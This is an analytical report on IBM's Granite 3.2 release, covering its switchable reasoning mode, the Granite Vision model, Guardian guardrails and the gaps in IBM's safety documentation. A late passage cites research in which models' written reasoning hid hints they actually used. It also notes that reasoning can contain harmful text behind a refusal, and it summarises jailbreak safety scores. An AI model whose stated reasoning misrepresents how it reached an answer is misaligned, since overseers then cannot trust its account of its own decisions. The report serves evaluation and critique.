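# IBM Granite 3.2: Switchable Reasoning, Granite Vision and Granite Guardian, and Their Safety Documentation

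## What IBM released in February 2025 and which documents came with it

Granite is IBM's family of AI models. Most are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and then produce their own, and most of these are small. The main Granite 3 models have two or eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also known as weights), few enough to run on a single graphics processor. IBM builds them for companies and governments rather than consumers. Its customers include banks, telephone companies and health services, and typical uses are routine tasks such as summarizing documents, sorting text into classes and pulling names out of contracts.

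IBM released Granite 3.2 on 26 February 2025. In the press release, IBM (2025) described it as small, practical AI for business, with three main parts.

The first part was Granite 3.2 Instruct, in sizes of two and eight billion parameters (2B and 8B). An instruct model is a language model trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, rather than merely continue the text it receives. Granite 3.2 Instruct added a switch that makes the model write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer.

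IBM also released Granite Vision 3.2 2B, its first official model that takes images as well as text, intended mainly for reading documents. It added new sizes of Granite Guardian, a family of guardrail models, which are separate models that check prompts or responses for risks and return a verdict. The 3.2 versions also give a confidence level for that verdict. According to *IBM Granite 3.2* (Plowden, 2025), the release also included time-series models that could now make daily and weekly forecasts, and a small embedding model, which turns text into numbers for use in search.

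Granite 3.2 is no longer current. IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* describes a much later generation. But 3.2 introduced reasoning and vision to the Granite family, so it is a useful example of how IBM documents the safety of a new feature.

### Open weights, and who does the safety work

IBM released all the 3.2 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The models have open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and run the models on their own machine without connecting to IBM. The licence allows people to use, change and resell the models, including for commercial purposes, provided that they keep the copyright and licence notices. The models come with no warranty.

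This changes who is responsible for what, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, fix a flaw for every customer at once and cut off an abuser. IBM cannot do any of this for a copy on somebody else's computer. In 2025 disclosures to a Stanford transparency project, IBM stated that it places no restrictions on the behaviour of models obtained as open source and has no data on how outsiders use Granite through any channel.

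The same model comes with different terms on watsonx.ai, IBM's commercial platform. Customers there agree not to use it for mass surveillance, malware, or fully automated decisions that put lives or legal rights at risk. IBM also protects them against certain intellectual property claims, a protection open-source users do not get.

The model itself may also differ slightly between platforms. Watsonx.ai serves Granite at 16-bit precision, while Ollama, a popular tool for running models locally, defaults to a version that stores each parameter in about four bits. A developer who downloads that version would need to check whether a published safety score still holds.

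In the disclosures, IBM advises developers to deploy models "with guardrails enabled", and it offers Guardian for this purpose. Guardian is a separate download, so open-source users have to install it themselves, connect it to the main model, choose which risks it should look for, and decide what happens when it detects one.

### The baseline: Granite 3.1

Soule and Bergmann (2024) announced the previous release in *IBM Granite 3.1* on 18 December 2024, only ten weeks before Granite 3.2. The main change was to the language models' context length, the amount of text a model can consider at one time. It rose from about 4,000 tokens (fragments of words) to 128,000, which Soule and Bergmann compare to a 300-page book. Guardian 3.1 got the same context length and a new check for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by calling other software. The check looks for calls that the model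 has made up or filled with the wrong values.

| | Granite 3.1, December 2024 | Granite 3.2, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Text models | 2B and 8B, plus two "mixture of experts" models (1B and 3B) that use only part of their parameters for each token | Instruct 2B and 8B, with reasoning that users can switch on or off |
| Vision | None | Vision 3.2 2B |
| Guardrails | Guardian 3.1 2B and 8B | Smaller Guardian 3.2 models that state their confidence |
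| Embedding | Four models, from 30 to 278 million parameters | One further 30-million-parameter model |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

When IBM launched Granite 3.0 in October 2024, it expected to add a longer context window and document understanding by the end of that year (IBM, 2024). The longer context window arrived on time, but the vision model was not released until Granite 3.2.

IBM documented Granite 3.1 less thoroughly than Granite 3.0, which had a long technical paper with a list of training datasets. The model card *Granite-3.1-8B-Base* (2024) listed the 3.1 paper as "coming soon", and when IBM described its training data for Stanford in 2025, it still cited the 3.0 paper.

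### Layers of documentation

In February 2025, a developer checking whether Granite 3.2 was safe to use had several kinds of documents to read, with quite different purposes.

The press release is for customers and journalists. It contains the main claims, including that instruction-following improved without any loss of safety, and its footnotes cite other documents for the results. One is a technical article that IBM published the same day, which explains the features and gives benchmark scores. Another is a research blog post on inference scaling, which means using more computation on an answer to improve it.

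IBM also published model cards with the release. A model card is the page published with a model that states its intended use, training data, test results and limitations. Developers are most likely to see this document because it is on the download page. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* reports that the details of the later Granite 4.0 models and datasets are available in machine-readable form, so a company can check them automatically against its own security rules.

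Research papers describe the methods and report the fuller experiments. The Guardian paper, *IBM Granite Guardian* (2024), dates from the time of the 3.1 release.

Two general documents, not tied to any one model's results, provide background for all of these. One is the AI Risk Atlas, IBM's public catalogue of AI risks. It sorts risks by whether they arise in what goes into a model, in what comes out, or outside the technology, as legal and social problems do. It also tags each risk as "traditional" if it applies to older kinds of AI too, "amplified" if generative AI makes it worse, or "new" if it is specific to generative AI. For example, personal information in training data is traditional, bias in training data is amplified, and prompt injection (hiding instructions in the input to hijack the model) is new. IBM drew on the Atlas when it chose the risks that Guardian looks for.

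The other general document is the Responsible Use Guide.

### What the Guide asks of developers

IBM's *Responsible Use Guide* is a twenty-page booklet for executives, product managers and developers who want to use open models in a business. Most of it describes what IBM does. There are four steps:

1. IBM collects data and puts each dataset through a legal and governance review before training.
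2. It trains the model on examples of good answers, then adjusts it further with reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the answers according to human preferences.
3. It runs benchmarks and red teaming, where people or automated tools attack the model to find its weaknesses. An outside company does some of this.
4. It collects feedback and uses it to improve later models.

The part addressed to developers is much shorter, roughly a page plus an appendix of tools. Its main idea is the "Swiss cheese" model of safety. IBM writes that "Effective risk mitigation does not mean zero risk." Every safeguard has holes, so a developer should stack several and hope the holes don't line up.

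This means running Guardian on the model's inputs and outputs. IBM suggests the 2B and 8B versions for risk assessment, monitoring and spot checks. Where speed matters more, it suggests a 38-million-parameter detector that detects only hate, abuse and profanity. Developers can also write their own risk definitions for Guardian.

IBM points to three public question sets for testing. AttaQ has 1,402 adversarial questions in seven classes, including violence, deception and substance abuse. ProvoQ has 2,705 provocative questions about stigmatized minorities in the United States, and SocialStigmaQA has roughly 10,000 prompts built around 93 social stigmas.

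All of this is sensible but rather general. The Guide includes no minimum score that a developer should reach before launch and no procedure for deciding that an application is too risky to build. IBM told Stanford that the Guide contains recommended and discouraged uses, but the closest it comes is a sentence on typical business tasks and some rows on misuse in a table of about forty risks at the back.

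The bigger problem for users of 3.2 is that the Guide predates it. In *Trustworthy AI at scale*, a post about its safety framework, IBM (2025) dates the Guide to October 2024, the month Granite 3.0 was released, and the Guide covers only the 3.0 generation of language and Guardian models. It therefore gives no advice on handling a chain of thought, such as whether to show it to users or run it through Guardian as well. It has one line on images, in a list of categories for safety training data. It describes Guardian's output as a plain yes or no and doesn't mention confidence.

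IBM does not seem to have revised the Guide for 3.2. Its 2025 disclosures, which also cover the later 3.3 model, still cite page 13 of the same file for Guardian, the page where it appears in the Granite 3.0 text. Developers using the new features had to rely on the model cards and papers instead.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

AttaQ-style questions test whether a model will say something harmful. They don't test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give someone real help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or to act on its own in ways its operators cannot control.

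In 2024 IBM signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul, where companies promised to set out how they would assess severe risks from their most advanced models and at what point those risks would become intolerable. IBM responded with its framework post of 7 February 2025, less than three weeks before Granite 3.2. The post repeats the four steps from the Guide and lists IBM's ethics principles, partnerships and open-source tools. It gives no threshold for any dangerous capability and reports no test for one. The Guide has none either, although its risk table includes "dangerous use", with plans for weapons or malware as the example.

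The later disclosures make it fairly clear that the omission goes beyond the two general documents. Stanford asked for a complete list of the risks that IBM considered when developing the model. IBM named seven: explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal information. These match the classes in AttaQ. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy are not on the list, though some questions under "harmful information" may touch on them.

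To meet IBM's safety threshold for release, a model must average at least 0.8 out of 1 across the seven classes of AttaQ. Granite 3.0 8B Instruct, the model whose scores IBM gave, averaged about 0.85, with scores ranging from 0.81 on personal information to 0.87 on deception.

The gap in testing may not matter much for a model with eight billion parameters in early 2025. Far more capable models were available to anyone with bad intentions, and IBM itself describes Granite as a small model for lower-risk tasks. These are decent reasons to run a short test rather than a long one, but they don't show what a test would find. Open weights also make it harder to justify postponing the test, because IBM cannot recall a model after release.

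### How outsiders have rated IBM's openness

IBM's reputation for openness is nevertheless very good, and most of it comes from one source. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM 95 points, while the average across 13 companies was about 41. The project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists 95 as the highest score in any of the three editions.

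Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the model behind that score as Granite 3.3, which IBM released in April 2025, not Granite 3.2. Even that label is approximate, because IBM's answers draw on several generations. The figures for training compute, energy and safety come from Granite 3.0, and others come from 4.0. One answer directly concerns 3.2, the release in which IBM began letting users see the model's chain of thought, which earned it a point.

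IBM earned its 95 points for real disclosures, some of them unusual. It published an estimated cost of $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model, named the companies that sell it data, and named two outside red-teaming firms, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer. Wan and colleagues count six questions that only IBM answered adequately. They also found that scores depend heavily on how much effort companies put in, and IBM was one of seven companies that wrote their own reports.

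Two of the five points that IBM missed concern safety and testing. IBM had not measured how much the training data of its Granite 3 models overlapped with the benchmarks, so some scores could partly reflect memorized answers. It also gave outsiders no way to reproduce a test of its safety training, because it had not compared the models before and after that training.

The index does not measure whether a model is safe or whether a company behaves well. A company can often earn a point by admitting that it does nothing. IBM got one for stating that it does not coordinate evaluations of Granite with any government body, and another for saying that it has no method of detecting text written by Granite. Inaccurate answers can also earn points. In one answer IBM reports an AttaQ score of 8.15, which is impossible on the 0-to-1 scale it uses four answers later, and it received points for both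 answers.

Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, expected some readers to mistake the index for a measure of responsibility, and warned that companies could use transparency as a shield against further scrutiny. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) states in its limitations section that "Transparency does not equate to responsibility." IBM Research's article on IBM's 95 points equates the two in its title, *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*. The article also cites other evidence, including about 80 written policies on how Granite should handle sensitive topics and an outside certification of IBM's AI management (ISO 42001). But these concern how IBM works, and a developer choosing a model still needs to know how that model behaves in tests.

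## Granite 3.2 Instruct: reasoning that can be switched on and off

A model that writes out its reasoning often does better on hard questions, but it takes longer and costs more to run. *Bringing reasoning to Granite* (Cox and Soule), IBM's announcement of a preview version, gives the example of asking "Where is Rome?" DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, wrote several paragraphs of thoughts before answering and took up to 50.9 seconds. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model without the reasoning, gave nearly the same answer in 11.2 seconds.

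IBM's solution was to let developers turn reasoning on or off for each request by setting thinking=True or thinking=False. In *What is a reasoning model?*, Bergmann credits Granite 3.2 as the first language model with such a switch. That is true only if the preview counts, because Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a similar feature, two days before the full release of Granite 3.2.

### How the switch works

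The switch adds a paragraph of text to the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A chat model receives the whole conversation as one long string that a small script called a chat template puts together. In the template IBM published on Hugging Face for the 2B model, thinking=True adds some sentences to the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's first message.

The extra sentences tell the model to answer "in a comprehensive and detailed way" and to work through a cycle of analysis, reassessment and reflection before settling on a solution. They also tell it to write its thoughts after "Here is my thought process:" and its answer after "Here is my response:".

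The template adds these sentences only if the developer has not supplied a system prompt, a list of tools or any documents. Otherwise, thinking=True does nothing, and there is no error message. This matters for IBM's customers because IBM advertises the model for uses that include answering from documents and calling tools, and many business applications have their own system prompt. A developer could copy the sentences into that prompt, but would first have to notice that the switch was not working.

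The two labels are also ordinary English. The template's configuration file defines special tokens to mark who is speaking and when the model calls a tool, but none to mark where a thought begins or ends. An application that hides the reasoning from users therefore has to search the output for "Here is my response:" and split the text there. This fails if the model rewords or omits the label.

The model card, IBM's *granite-3.2-8b-instruct*, shows the same problem answered in both modes: how many litres of a 70% acid solution must someone add to 10 litres of a 30% solution to get a 50% mixture? The original 10 litres contain 3 litres of pure acid, and x litres of the stronger solution add another 0.7x. Half of the final mixture should be acid, so:

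3 + 0.7x = 0.5(10 + x)

This simplifies to 0.2x = 2, and x is 10.

With thinking on, the model lists six steps under the first label. It sets up the equation there but doesn't solve it. Under the second label, it sets up the equation again, solves it and checks the result. With thinking off, it defines x, writes the equation and solves it in about half the space. Both answers are correct.

The model shows its working with reasoning on or off, and on this problem turning it on mostly adds repetition and a final check. A harder problem would have demonstrated the feature better.

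### How IBM trained the model to reason

Cox and Soule write that, to make its small reasoning model, IBM applied reinforcement learning directly to Granite 3.1 8B Instruct, which already had safety training, and that this helps preserve the original model's safety and general performance. The obvious alternative in early 2025 was distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate the written reasoning of a large one, as DeepSeek had done with R1 and several smaller models.

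They don't name the method, but Soule and Bergmann, in *IBM Granite 3.3*, the announcement of the next version, identify it as Thought Preference Optimization (TPO). The method comes from *Thinking LLMs* (2024), a paper by researchers at Meta, the University of California, Berkeley, and New York University. It works like this:

1. The researchers ask an instruct model to write its thoughts and then a response.
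2. The model produces eight different outputs for each question.
3. A second model, the judge, scores the responses. It never sees the thoughts.
4. The researchers pair the best output with the worst, thoughts included, and train the model to prefer the best.
5. They repeat the process with new questions, for up to four rounds.

The idea is that useful thoughts lead to better responses, so the model learns to think well without anyone having to define good thinking. IBM seems to have followed the paper closely, since Granite's two labels match those in one of the paper's prompts word for word.

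The experiments in *Thinking LLMs* used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model about the size of the larger Granite. One test was AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares two answers to the same instruction and the score is the percentage of comparisons won. Llama initially scored 24.9%. Asking it to think, with no further training, lowered the score to 17.3%. After TPO, Llama scored 52.5%.

A copy of Llama trained in the same way but without any thoughts reached 48.4%. So about 23.5 of the 27.6 points gained came from preference training in general, and only about 4 came from the thinking. A big rise on this kind of test after TPO therefore doesn't show that the chain of thought caused it.

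It is hard to tell how far IBM departed from the original recipe. Around the time of the release, IBM's Hugging Face page for the 8B model had a row of zeros where a research paper's number would normally go.

### Did anything get worse?

In the press release, IBM claims that the 8B model made double-digit gains on ArenaHard and AlpacaEval "without degradation of safety or performance elsewhere". ArenaHard is another test in which a judge model compares answers, using harder requests. The card has the scores to check this:

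| Benchmark | 8B: 3.1 | 8B: 3.2 | Change | 2B: 3.1 | 2B: 3.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 37.58 | 55.25 | +17.67 | 23.30 | 24.86 | +1.56 |
| AlpacaEval-2 | 30.34 | 61.19 | +30.85 | 27.17 | 34.51 | +7.34 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 73.20 | 74.31 | +1.11 | 63.59 | 61.55 | −2.04 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 66.77 | 66.79 | +0.02 | 57.11 | 57.18 | +0.07 |
| PopQA (facts) | 28.70 | 28.04 | −0.66 | 20.55 | 20.56 | +0.01 |
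| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 65.84 | 66.92 | +1.08 | 59.79 | 59.80 | +0.01 |
| BigBenchHard (hard reasoning) | 68.55 | 64.77 | −3.78 | 54.46 | 52.27 | −2.19 |
| DROP (reading) | 50.78 | 50.95 | +0.17 | 18.68 | 21.12 | +2.44 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.15 | 81.65 | +2.50 | 67.55 | 67.02 | −0.53 |
| HumanEval (code) | 89.63 | 89.35 | −0.28 | 79.45 | 80.13 | +0.68 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 85.79 | 85.72 | −0.07 | 75.26 | 73.39 | −1.87 |
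| AttaQ (safety) | 85.73 | 85.42 | −0.31 | 84.70 | 83.23 | −1.47 |

For the 8B model, the claim is mostly right. The gains are large, and most of the other scores hardly move. But the BigBenchHard score fell by almost four points, which is awkward because the benchmark is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks and reasoning was the main purpose of the release.

The AlpacaEval gain is also slightly uncertain, because the card gives Granite 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct exactly the same score, 30.34. That may be a coincidence, or someone may have copied a number into the wrong row. The ArenaHard gain doesn't depend on that score.

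The 2B model did much less well. It gained under two points on ArenaHard and lost two on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions. It also scored lower on safety, reasoning and one of the code tests. These results conflict with Plowden's claim that reasoning significantly improves the ability of both sizes to follow complex instructions, "with no sacrifice to general performance". Plowden does call the feature "experimental", a word that doesn't appear in the press release or the 8B card.

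A more basic problem with the table is that IBM doesn't say whether thinking was on or off for any of the scores. According to a note with the results for the next version, Granite 3.3, on NVIDIA's model site, the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores come from runs with thinking=True. If IBM tested 3.2 the same way, the other ten benchmarks, including AttaQ, probably ran with thinking off. The small changes in most of those rows fit this explanation but don't prove it.

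It matters because the safety claim would then rest on a test of the model with reasoning turned off. Such a test is still useful, since it shows that the extra training did little harm to the ordinary mode, but it would leave the safety of the reasoning mode untested.

IBM staff evidently saw the need for a comparison. IBM's *Added thinking ablation evaluation results* proposes adding a table to the 2B card, and a matching proposal covered the 8B card. An ablation is a test that removes one feature to see what difference it makes. The 8B card still has only the one table.

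### What an AttaQ score means

IBM's own researchers, Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues (2023), collected the AttaQ questions in three ways, described in *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*. They took opening messages from conversations in which people had tried to make an AI assistant misbehave. They had a language model write questions about topics such as deception and drug abuse. They also used a Wikipedia list of 94 crimes, generating the actions involved in each crime and then questions a would-be criminal might ask.

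To score an answer, they gave it and the question to a reward model, which is a model trained to predict how much people would like a response. They limited the raw score r to the range from −8 to 1 and rescaled it:

score = (r + 8) / 9

A raw score of −0.3 therefore becomes about 0.86. A model's result is its average score over all the questions. The Granite card reports this average multiplied by 100.

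A score of 85 is an average, not the percentage of answers that were safe. A model could reach it with fairly good answers to all 1,402 questions, or with very good answers to 95% of them and terrible answers to the other 70. That difference would matter a great deal to a company using the model, but the average doesn't show it. The reward model also measures more than safety. Kour and colleagues acknowledge that it was also trained for helpfulness, although they looked through the scores and thought it captured harmlessness well.

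Chance alone could shift each model's result in the table by about half a point if individual answers typically vary by about 0.2 around the average (a guess, as the card gives no spread). The 8B model's drop of 0.31 is within that range. The 2B model's drop of 1.47 is harder to attribute to chance, though its score is still close to that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much larger model.

All the AttaQ questions are in English, but the card lists twelve supported languages, so the result provides no evidence about safety in the other eleven.

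### The comparison with DeepSeek's small models

IBM's most striking safety result is Granite's lead over two models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. On AttaQ, Granite scored 85.42, about twice the distilled Llama 8B's 42.87 and the distilled Qwen 7B's 42.45. The card also lists Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 83.43 and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct at 81.90, so distillation appears to have made two fairly safe models much less safe. Cox and Soule encourage this reading by naming the Instruct models as DeepSeek's starting points and writing that techniques like those behind R1 "can degrade model safety".

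According to DeepSeek's paper on R1, the distilled models started from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not from the Instruct models in IBM's table. Llama-3.1-8B is the base model from before Meta's instruction and safety training, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a specialist mathematics model. Neither had the Instruct models' safety training, so distillation could not have removed it.

The models in this comparison therefore differ in at least two ways: how they were taught to reason and how much safety training they had beforehand. IBM could have separated the two effects by distilling R1 into Granite 3.1 8B Instruct and comparing the result with Granite 3.2. Distillation would quite possibly have done some damage, but we can't tell how much from these numbers.

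They are still useful to someone choosing between the finished models, because the distilled models do far worse on AttaQ than Granite, whatever the reason.

### Rivalling GPT-4o takes more than the switch

In the press release, IBM also claims that Granite 3.2 8B can rival much larger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on two mathematics tests. AIME2024 consists of problems from a competition for strong American school students, and MATH500 has 500 problems of varying difficulty. IBM says the result requires "novel inference scaling methods", so setting thinking=True is not enough to achieve it.

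The method is called particle filtering. As *Entropic Particle Filtering (ePF)* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the language model starts several solutions to the same problem, called "particles". A second model, the process reward model, scores each partial solution. The system then draws a new set of particles at random from these, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be drawn, and the language model continues from the new set. The cycle repeats until the solutions are complete.

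Suppose four partial solutions have weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The first has a 40% chance of filling each place in the next round, and the last has a 10% chance. A promising start will probably get several copies, while a poor one will probably disappear. The draw is random because early scores can be wrong, and a solution that begins badly may still turn out to be right. Giannone and colleagues found that this protection sometimes fails when the reward model is too confident early on, and nearly all the particles become copies of the same few attempts.

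The gains don't seem to depend on the thinking switch. Red Hat, which IBM owns, published *How particle filtering makes small LLMs think big* (2025) on 6 February, almost three weeks before Granite 3.2 appeared. It reported that a model it called only "Granite 8B" beat GPT-4o on two tests with particle filtering, solving 78% of MATH500 and 16.6% of AIME2024, or about five problems out of 30. Red Hat's *Reasoning versus inference-time scaling* (2025) also reported that the method brought a seven-billion-parameter model level with OpenAI's o1-preview on MATH500.

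A developer who turns on thinking and does nothing else gets one chain of thought and no reward model to check it. Bergmann, writing for IBM, concedes that the training behind Granite 3.2 had no meaningful effect on mathematics or coding. To get the advertised results, a company would have to run a second model and pay for many attempts at each problem, which makes a small model less appealing.

### What the cards warn about

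The card for the previous model, IBM's *granite-3.1-8b-instruct* (2024), has a one-paragraph limitations section. In it, IBM warns that the model may give "inaccurate, biased, or unsafe responses" and may perform less well outside English. IBM suggests adding a few examples to the prompt to help with other languages, and urges developers to do safety testing and tuning for their own tasks.

The 3.2 card covers ethical considerations and limitations in two sentences, which state that the model builds on Granite 3.1 and that all the considerations and limitations of the earlier model "remain relevant". This is true, but a developer has to find the 3.1 card to learn what they are. The 3.2 card also lists no new limitations, even though the model produces a new kind of output.

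The chain of thought can contain something harmful even when the final response is a refusal. TPO does little to prevent this, because the judge scores only the response. A developer who shows the reasoning to users, saves it in logs or passes it to another program needs to check it too, perhaps with Guardian.

Hiding the reasoning is not completely reliable either. *Thinking LLMs* aims to show users only the response, which it separates from the reasoning by searching for fixed labels, as a Granite developer must. It reports that the rate of formatting errors kept fluctuating during training and was sometimes hard to control, so it treated badly formatted outputs as bad examples. IBM gives no error rate for Granite.

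The reasoning may also be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. Bergmann describes Anthropic research in which two larger models were given hints about the correct answer, but the hints rarely appeared in their reasoning. It isn't safe to assume that Granite's reasoning is more complete. If a bank keeps the chain of thought as a record of why it turned down a loan, that record could be misleading. A sentence or two on each of these points would have made the card much more useful.

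Granite 3.3 replaced the English labels with tags around the thoughts and the response, which made them easier for software to find. IBM also added a second kind of reinforcement learning aimed at mathematics. Soule and Bergmann put the 8B model just behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MATH500, this time without mentioning particle filtering.

In IBM's *Granite 4.2*, full thinking has become the default, but developers can turn it off or choose a low-effort mode. The model also reasons about which tool to use before calling it, whereas the 3.2 template ignored the thinking switch whenever a developer supplied tools.

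## Granite Vision 3.2: a document-reading model and its safety tests

Much of the information in business documents is in tables, charts and forms, which a text-only model cannot process. Granite Vision 3.2 2B takes an image and a written question in English, and replies in text. A user might give it a photo of a receipt and ask for the total, or ask whether a form is missing a signature.

### How the model reads a page

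*Granite Vision* (Arbelle, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's three parts. An image encoder, SigLIP, turns the picture into numbers that represent its contents. A connector, a small two-layer neural network, converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for words. The language model, Granite 3.1 2B Instruct, then processes the image and the question together and writes an answer. The "2B" counts only the language model's parameters. All three parts together have about three billion.

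SigLIP processes images at 384 by 384 pixels, a resolution too low to show the small print on a full page. Granite Vision therefore uses an overview of the page and up to ten close-up tiles, arranged to fit the page's shape.

IBM trained the model in three stages:

1. It trained only the connector, on 558,000 images with captions.
2. It trained the connector and the language model together on the same images. It then kept the new connector but went back to the original language model, because this gave a better starting point for the last stage.
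3. It trained both again on about 20 million pairs of images and text, this time with questions and instructions.

SigLIP stayed the same through all three training stages, but the last stage changed the language model, so the AttaQ score of Granite 3.1 2B Instruct doesn't apply to Granite Vision. None of the stages was specifically about safety. The model probably also lost some of its ability with text. IBM recommends its ordinary language models for text-only tasks, and Arbelle and colleagues list preserving "language-only capabilities" as future work.

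### What IBM trained it on

For the document data, IBM built DocFM, a collection of 85 million pages, of which about 65 million come from PDFs on the web and 20 million from Wikipedia. In the press release, IBM writes of "85 million PDFs", which seems to confuse pages with files, since Arbelle and colleagues count only 4.6 million different PDF files from the web.

IBM made training questions from part of DocFM. It gave Mixtral, a language model from the French company Mistral, text versions of 2.4 million pages, and Mixtral produced about 20 million questions with answers. Mixtral had only this text to work from. Other software had turned the charts into tables and replaced the pictures with captions, so a mistake in that conversion could become a wrong answer in the training data. IBM tried using vision models to remove made-up answers, but decided the improvement didn't justify the extra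 computation.

IBM filtered the data for legal and safety reasons. After a legal review of the public datasets, it removed any that had unclear licences or came from outside the United States, along with data that broke its rules on personal information. It also blurred faces, deleted duplicates and used detection software to remove child sexual abuse material. For the web pages, it chose about 45,000 domains in advance, partly to avoid hateful or abusive text.

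These are sensible steps, but Arbelle and colleagues don't report how much material each one removed or missed. Blurring faces also doesn't hide a name and address on a scanned form.

### How well it reads documents

IBM (2025) reports in the model card that Granite Vision 3.2 scored 0.89 out of 1 on DocVQA, which tests whether a model can find information in the text of a document. It scored 0.87 on ChartQA, which asks questions about charts and requires some reasoning. Both scores were higher than those of the four other small models on the card.

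The press release goes further. In it, IBM claims that Granite Vision matches or exceeds Meta's Llama 3.2 11B and Mistral's Pixtral 12B, both several times its size, on four benchmarks. The card and the paper together have most of the numbers needed to check this:

| Benchmark | Granite Vision 3.2 | Llama 3.2 11B | Pixtral 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (documents) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
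| OCRBench (reading text in images) | 0.77 | not given | 0.66 |
| AI2D (school science diagrams) | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

The claim is roughly right for the first three benchmarks but wrong for AI2D, where Granite is 15 points behind Llama. The Llama scores come from published results rather than IBM's own tests, so small differences may not mean much, but the AI2D gap is large.

### How safely it answers

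To test safety, Arbelle and colleagues gave the model risky images and instructions from two public benchmarks and had OpenAI's GPT-4V score its answers from 0 to 10, with higher scores being safer. The first benchmark, VLGuard, covers privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech. The second, RTVLM, has 5,200 examples, and IBM used its questions on misleading claims, politics and race, and its jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training.

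The results, however, are for Granite-Vision-3.1-2B, not Granite Vision 3.2. The paper, dated 14 February 2025, names the earlier model in a footnote, and the paper's DocVQA and ChartQA scores match those on the card for the January preview, IBM's *granite-vision-3.1-2b-preview* (2025). IBM doesn't seem to have published a revised paper. The 3.2 card lists thirteen benchmarks, none of them about safety.

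The safety scores for 3.2 appeared on the card for the next version, IBM's *granite-vision-3.3-2b* (2025), which came out on 11 June. By then, 3.2 had been available for 15 weeks. The table combines the two sources:

| Test | LLaVA-1.5 7B | SmolVLM | Phi-3.5-vision | Granite 3.1 preview | Granite 3.2 | Granite 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard: unsafe | 5.3 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
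| VLGuard: safe and unsafe mixed | 7.4 | 7.7 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| RTVLM: misleading claims | 8.6 | 5.6 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| RTVLM: politics | 7.3 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| RTVLM: race | 7.2 | 4.6 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| RTVLM: jailbreaks | 4.4 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 7.5 |

The last two columns come from the 3.3 card. IBM doesn't name the judge there, but the card's scores for the preview are within 0.2 of those in the paper, so the two sets are probably comparable.

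Arbelle and colleagues conclude that Granite Vision "performs comparably to other baselines". That is fair for LLaVA, an older model, but not for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision, which did better on every test and scored more than twice as high on jailbreaks. They also describe Granite Vision as the lightest model in the comparison, but by their own figures SmolVLM is smaller, with 2.2 billion parameters to Granite Vision's roughly three billion.

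Granite Vision 3.2 was safer than a developer would have expected from the paper. Its jailbreak score was 1.7 points higher than the preview's, though still about three points lower than Phi's. IBM doesn't explain the improvement.

The two sources also disagree about the mixed VLGuard test. Arbelle and colleagues describe it as unsafe images with safe instructions, while the 3.3 card describes it as safe images with unsafe instructions. The card is probably right, because VLGuard pairs each safe image with both a safe and an unsafe instruction, but gives each unsafe image only one instruction.

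### Safety vectors: recognising a harmful input

The paper's second test asks whether the model can recognise a harmful input. For this, Arbelle and colleagues used what they call safety vectors, which come from the model's attention heads. An attention head is a component that combines information from different parts of the input, and its output is a list of numbers, or vector. Granite Vision has many heads, and the outputs of a few differ reliably between harmful and harmless inputs. The method finds those heads:

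1. The researchers label a small number of inputs as harmful or harmless.
2. They run each one through the model and record the output of every head at the last token.
3. For each head, they calculate the average output for the harmful examples and the average for the harmless ones.
4. They check how many of the examples each head would classify correctly if it chose the closer average, and keep the best heads.
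5. When a new input arrives, each of these heads chooses the closer average, and the majority decides.

"Closer" means having the higher cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point in the same direction. If h is the head's output and m is the average for a class, then:

similarity = (h · m) / (|h| × |m|)

The top is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors.

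As an invented example with two numbers per vector, suppose a head's average is (2, 4) for harmful inputs and (5, 1) for harmless ones, and a new input produces (2, 3). Its similarity to the harmful average is 16 / (3.61 × 4.47), or about 0.99. Its similarity to the harmless average is 13 / (3.61 × 5.10), or about 0.71. This head therefore classifies the input as harmful. If 13 of 20 heads do the same, the input counts as harmful.

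The earlier research behind the method used about 20 examples per class and kept 20 heads, less than 5% of the total. Arbelle and colleagues don't state how many examples or heads they used.

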